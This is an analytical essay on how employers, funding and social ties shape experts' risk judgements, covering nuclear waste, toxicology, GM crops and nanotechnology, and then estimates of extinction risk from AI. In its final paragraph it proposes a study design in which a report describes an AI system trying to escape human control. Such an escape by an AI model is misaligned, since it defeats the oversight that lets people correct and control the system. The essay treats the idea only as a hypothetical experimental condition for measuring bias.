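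Scientists' ratings also varied with their employer, whatever their field. Those in universities and in state and local government rated the nuclear risks higher than business consultants and scientists in private laboratories or federal organisations did. Profit can't be the whole explanation, because federal organisations don't sell nuclear power. The differences were statistically significant, but in a sample this large they could still be small. With two groups of 500 people, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation would pass the usual test for significance.

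Toxicologists gave a clearer sign of bias. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a 1992 survey of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Industry toxicologists thought chemicals were less harmful than toxicologists in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests predict effects on human health. But when the question described an animal test that had found evidence of cancer, they tended to be less confident than the other toxicologists that the result was relevant to people.

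Someone who trusts a method shouldn't trust it less because of the result. Toxicologists may have had a good reason to trust animal tests less when the tests found evidence of cancer. The tests often use very high doses, so a toxicologist might reasonably expect more false alarms than false reassurance. But that wouldn't explain why toxicologists in industry made the distinction more than others did. The public did the opposite, and trusted animal tests much more when they found evidence of cancer.

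Similar surveys in Canada and Britain also linked toxicologists' views to their employers. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that Canadian toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their employer, gender and general outlook on the world. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* found that British toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than academics did. The British toxicologists also disagreed considerably about how toxic certain chemicals were, even after reading summaries of the animal studies, so their disagreement wasn't just due to having seen different evidence.

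### Gene-modified crops

Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists about releasing genetically modified (GM) crops into the environment. Each scientist ranked 36 statements from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. Each end of the scale had only a few places, so the scientists had to choose which statements to rank as their strongest views. The researchers then looked for scientists with similar rankings and found two groups, which together covered 92% of the sample.

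The first group stressed that nobody can predict the environmental effects. The second thought GM crops were useful and posed no risks that ordinary crops don't. After leaving out one scientist whose answers ran opposite to the first group's, the researchers had 56 people to compare:

| Scientists | Stressed unpredictability | Saw useful crops with no unique risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists | 13 | 0 |
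| Molecular biologists with only public funding | 7 | 7 |
| Molecular biologists with some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 15 |
| Conventional plant breeders | 4 | 2 |
| Other disciplines | 6 | 1 |

Funding seems to matter within a single field, since 15 of the 16 molecular biologists with industry money were in the favourable group, compared with half of those without it. Training seems to matter too, because the ecologists' views differed from those of the molecular biologists without industry money, though both groups had public funding.

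The effect of funding is less clear among molecular biologists at universities. Seven out of ten of those with only public money were in the favourable group, as were five out of six of those with some industry money. Most of the contrast comes from ten people who worked for GM companies, all of whom were favourable, and four who did risk research at an independent foundation, none of whom were. Kvakkestad and colleagues point out that such employers may recruit people who already agree with them or change the opinions of those they hire, but their study can't separate the two effects.

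The groups seldom contradicted each other directly. The wary group agreed most strongly that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict the risk, while the favourable group agreed most strongly that GM crops raise the same kinds of environmental issue as conventional ones. Each group was almost neutral about the other's statement. They did disagree about whether commercial interests distort the industry's research. The favourable group, which included nearly everyone with industry funding, trusted that research.

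### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology involves engineering materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017) describes a 2007 study in which Powell interviewed scientists at an American research university. Some were "upstream" scientists, who develop such materials, and others were "downstream" scientists, such as toxicologists, who study their effects. Most of the upstream scientists saw no new or substantial risk, while most of the downstream scientists worried about risks that nobody had foreseen. Much of the disagreement was about whether the materials were really new.

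Johansson also observed laboratories in Sweden in 2003–2004 and in California in 2009, and interviewed 74 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists. He found the same divide, although both groups had the same idea of safe conduct in the laboratory, so the developers were not simply careless. However, all the toxicologists were in California, and he observed them two years after Powell's study. If he already knew its result, that may have affected what he noticed.

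Developers can still worry more than the public about some risks. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked 363 leading nanotechnology researchers and 1,015 American adults the same questions. The public was more worried about five of the seven risks, including lost jobs, lost privacy and self-replicating robots, while the researchers were more worried about pollution and new health problems. Scheufele and colleagues suggest that one reason is that scientists and policymakers had been discussing those two risks for some time with little media coverage.

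These results are consistent with Powell's, because a nanotechnologist can be more worried about health than a member of the public but less worried than a toxicologist.

None of these surveys shows which scientists were right. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses, and the later ones didn't separate expertise from social and demographic differences that also affect opinions about risk.

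The second problem also affects comparisons between experts. If more men than women worked in industrial toxicology, for example, some of the apparent effect of employers could be due to gender. In the study of GM crops, age and gender made no significant difference, but 56 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Whether AI reverses the pattern

In these disputes, people who developed a technology usually rated its risks lower than people who studied its effects. AI looks like the opposite case, because some of the loudest warnings come from the people building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, collects several of these warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a disaster for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI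 called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". AI experts were also more worried than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

AI safety researchers are closer to being the equivalent of toxicologists than superforecasters are, because they study AI's effects for a living. They tend to be more worried than other AI researchers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people working on long-term risks from AI. The 44 who replied gave a median chance of 30% that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what people intended. In AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers gave median chances of 5% to 10% for extinction or disempowerment. A drastically worse future need not involve either, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference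 is in the same direction as in nanotechnology, with the people who study the risks more worried.

Within the field, AI mostly follows the old pattern. What is new is that heads of leading companies talk openly about their product ending civilisation. Recruitment could explain this. Some AI companies attracted people who already thought the technology was dangerous and wanted to build it themselves, whereas GM companies may have attracted scientists who already thought the crops were safe. Altman made that remark in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, and Anthropic grew partly out of similar worries.

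Whether people think a technology is really new may predict their worry better than whether they help to build it. Molecular biologists who saw GM crops as a continuation of ordinary breeding were relaxed about the risks, as were nanotechnologists who thought their materials were nothing new. This explanation may also fit the AI dispute, in which many developers think they are building something without precedent, while sceptical forecasters compare AI with earlier technologies that people overestimated.

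### Ties to effective altruism

Critics of the 2022 tournament object that many of its experts came from one social movement, effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists conclude that preventing human extinction is one of the best ways. According to the organisers' report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An invitation to apply had appeared on the movement's online forum.

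Excluding the AI experts with such ties could lower the group's median a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the ties relate to their estimates. The 42% covers experts from all fields, but if it also held for the thirty or so AI experts, about 13 of them would have such ties. If those 13 gave the 13 highest estimates of extinction from AI, removing them would leave 17 people, whose median would be the ninth-lowest answer in the original group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, so the new median would probably be close to that, and the gap with the superforecasters' 0.38% would disappear. If the ties were unrelated to people's estimates, removing those 13 would leave the median at about 3%.

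This form of selection could therefore explain anything from none to all of the tournament's gap. It probably explains part of it, since people who attend such meetups are likely to be more worried than average, but not all of them more worried than everyone else. The 2026 LEAP panel, which was recruited differently, had a much smaller gap. That fits this explanation, although the procedure had also changed.

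Even a strong link between meetups and worry could have several causes. Worried people may seek out the movement, its members may persuade newcomers, or meetups may be where people first hear good arguments. Field attributes much of the difference in concern among AI experts to how familiar they are with safety research, but the same uncertainty about cause and effect applies. An ecologist could also say that molecular biologists would worry more if they knew more ecology.

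Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title by doing well on short-range questions, where predicting that little will change is often a good strategy. People who tend to expect continuity may do well on such questions and then give low probabilities to unprecedented events, regardless of how likely those events are. The way the tournament selected its participants could therefore have widened the gap between the two groups by lowering the superforecasters' estimates as well as raising the experts'.

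### Shared funding and culture

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that the field of AI safety grew out of overlapping communities interested in effective altruism and existential risk, whose members read the same forums, take the same career advice and enter the same prize competitions. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the dominant approach in their own field, the study of existential risk, for relying on moral views that few people share and for neglecting established methods of risk assessment. They also reported that colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly out of fear that funders would react badly.

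If researchers expect to lose grants for dissenting, their field will look more united in print than it is. This is a more serious problem than researchers reading the same work, because it hides the objections an outsider would most want to hear. The experience of two authors doesn't show how common such pressure is, but it is a reason not to assume that safety researchers who agree reached their conclusions independently.

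The tournament showed smaller signs of dependence among estimates. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the danger, and four of them were exactly 5%. One biology expert later wrote that they had gone along with everyone else's predictions on AI because they had little to contribute. But everyone received the same background material, so it can explain the difference between the experts and the superforecasters only if the experts relied on it more.

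Two facts count against the idea that the movement and its funders produced the worry. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else, and few of them can have belonged to the AI safety community. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, also paid for the adversarial collaboration in which sceptics put the risk at 0.12%. A funder that wanted only alarming results would have had little reason to do so. Shared culture explains estimates of 20% or 30% among safety researchers better than it explains the 5% among AI researchers in general.

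### Who profits from fear and from reassurance

Many critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. A system that could end civilisation must be powerful, which may impress investors. Strict safety rules may also be easier for a large company to follow than for a new competitor.

Altman's 2015 warning is poor evidence that warnings about AI are advertising, because he had no AI company to advertise at the time. Advertising also can't explain why Hinton and Bengio are worried, as neither runs a company that sells AI models. If the fear were a sales pitch, the companies' leaders should sound more worried in public than in private, but Jacob Coxon, who gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic, described senior staff as more frightened in private than in the press.

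The charge of self-interest is more convincing when applied to what AI companies choose to emphasise. A company gains most if people believe that its technology is immensely powerful and that only it can be trusted to build it. Its leaders can sincerely fear AI and still describe the danger in a way that encourages both beliefs. Their warnings are therefore better evidence about the risk than about who should manage it.

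Other people gain from playing the risk down. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train AI, so limits on training would probably reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly disputed Hinton's figures. Machine-learning researchers may want to avoid rules that would restrict their work. Writers who say the fears are overblown need to keep their readers, just as safety groups need to keep their donors.

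The studies of earlier technologies support this suspicion more than the first. Scientists with ties to industry were less worried about nuclear waste in the United States, chemicals in three countries and GM crops in Scandinavia. None of these studies found that industry scientists exaggerated the danger. This history alone would suggest that commercial interests lower estimates of AI risk more often than they raise them.

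There is little direct evidence that interests shape experts' risk judgements. The LEAP panel's early waves found no systematic differences between industry experts and other experts, but the questions were mostly about AI's progress. Individual careers are also inconclusive. Yann LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta and does not fear extinction from AI, while Hinton spent ten years at Google and left to warn about that risk.

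### Who counts as a scientist on the question

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists distinguish science from non-science, often to gain authority or resources or to keep rivals out. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted more public support for science. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observation when his rivals were clergymen, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when they were engineers. Both descriptions were partly true, and Tyndall chose the one that excluded the rival.

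Ecologists and molecular biologists had a similar dispute over genetically engineered microbes, giving regulators very different advice while each claimed to speak for science. In the AI dispute, LeCun says that many safety researchers have an agenda. Field, by contrast, finds that many skilled machine-learning researchers lack "safety literacy", which suggests that building AI isn't enough to make someone an expert on its dangers.

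Participants in the 2022 tournament also disputed who counted as an expert or a superforecaster. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A less worried participant thought most of the worried camp had only a surface-level understanding of the field. A third believed that the organisers had wrongly counted him or her as a superforecaster. Each objection gave readers a reason to discount somebody's estimate.

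Disputes over who counts as an expert on extinction risk from AI matter because the choice of experts largely determines the risk estimate. A newspaper that reports what "AI experts" believe takes a side in these disputes, usually without explaining why.

Some boundaries are justified, and one drawn in nanotechnology has held up well so far. Granqvist and Laurila studied how the field emerged in the United States between 1986 and 2005. Futurists outside mainstream science had popularized the idea with stories about machines that would build things atom by atom. Scientists benefited from the public interest, but this later made it harder to separate their work from the futurists' ideas. Those who dismissed self-replicating machines as fiction have not been proved wrong, and the nanotechnology weapons that worried participants at the 2008 conference in Oxford still do not exist.

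AI safety also began largely outside universities, among people whom many computer scientists regarded as futurists. But AI systems can now do many things that sceptics once thought were decades away, while atom-by-atom manufacturing has made much less progress. Critics saw the two groups of futurists as similar, and only later events showed how their predictions differed. Being outside mainstream science was therefore a poor guide to whether someone's predictions deserved attention.

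### Why a motive does not show an error

An expert's interest in a conclusion reduces the weight of their word, but doesn't make the conclusion false. Suppose the head of an AI company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was serious, because warnings attract investors. The warning would then add no evidence, like the disciples' agreement with their guru in Goldman's example, but it would also give the listener no reason to worry less.

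The same is true of reassurance. Nearly all the scientists with GM industry funding thought the crops posed no unique risks, and they had an obvious interest in thinking so. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed two decades of evidence and found no conclusive proof that GM crops had caused environmental problems, though they described herbicide-resistant weeds as a major problem for farmers. The industry funding was a good reason to distrust the funded scientists' opinion as evidence, but anyone who rejected the opinion for that reason might have been wrong about the crops.

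Interests also affect judgements more when the evidence is less conclusive. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that values and ideology influence scientists' judgements particularly at the limits of their expertise. No group has tested expertise in extinction from AI, so there is little to correct any group's biases. Everyone in the dispute can therefore easily list the other side's motives, and doing so seldom changes anyone's mind.

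The most direct way to show an error is to compare judgements with outcomes. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, did this for judgements of how likely potentially lethal events were. Professional risk assessors and ordinary people both ranked the events in roughly the right order but had trouble estimating the actual probabilities. Nobody can run such a test for human extinction. On the tournament's short-range questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate, so there is no sign there that interests had badly distorted either group's judgement in general.

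A study could also follow individual AI researchers as they change jobs. If they became less worried after joining a company and more worried after leaving it, the employer would probably be influencing them. If their estimates stayed the same, differences between companies would have to come from recruitment. A few well-known resignations can't provide this evidence, because people who leave quietly, or who join a company and stop worrying, rarely make the news.

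A third test would look for the double standard found among the toxicologists. Researchers could write two versions of a report on an AI safety test, with the same method in both, but with the system trying to escape human control in only one. They would give each expert one version at random and ask how reliable the method was. If safety researchers rated the method higher when the result was alarming, or company employees rated it higher when the result was reassuring, that group would be judging the evidence partly by its conclusion. Readers could then give that group's estimates less weight without waiting until 2100 to see whether they were right.
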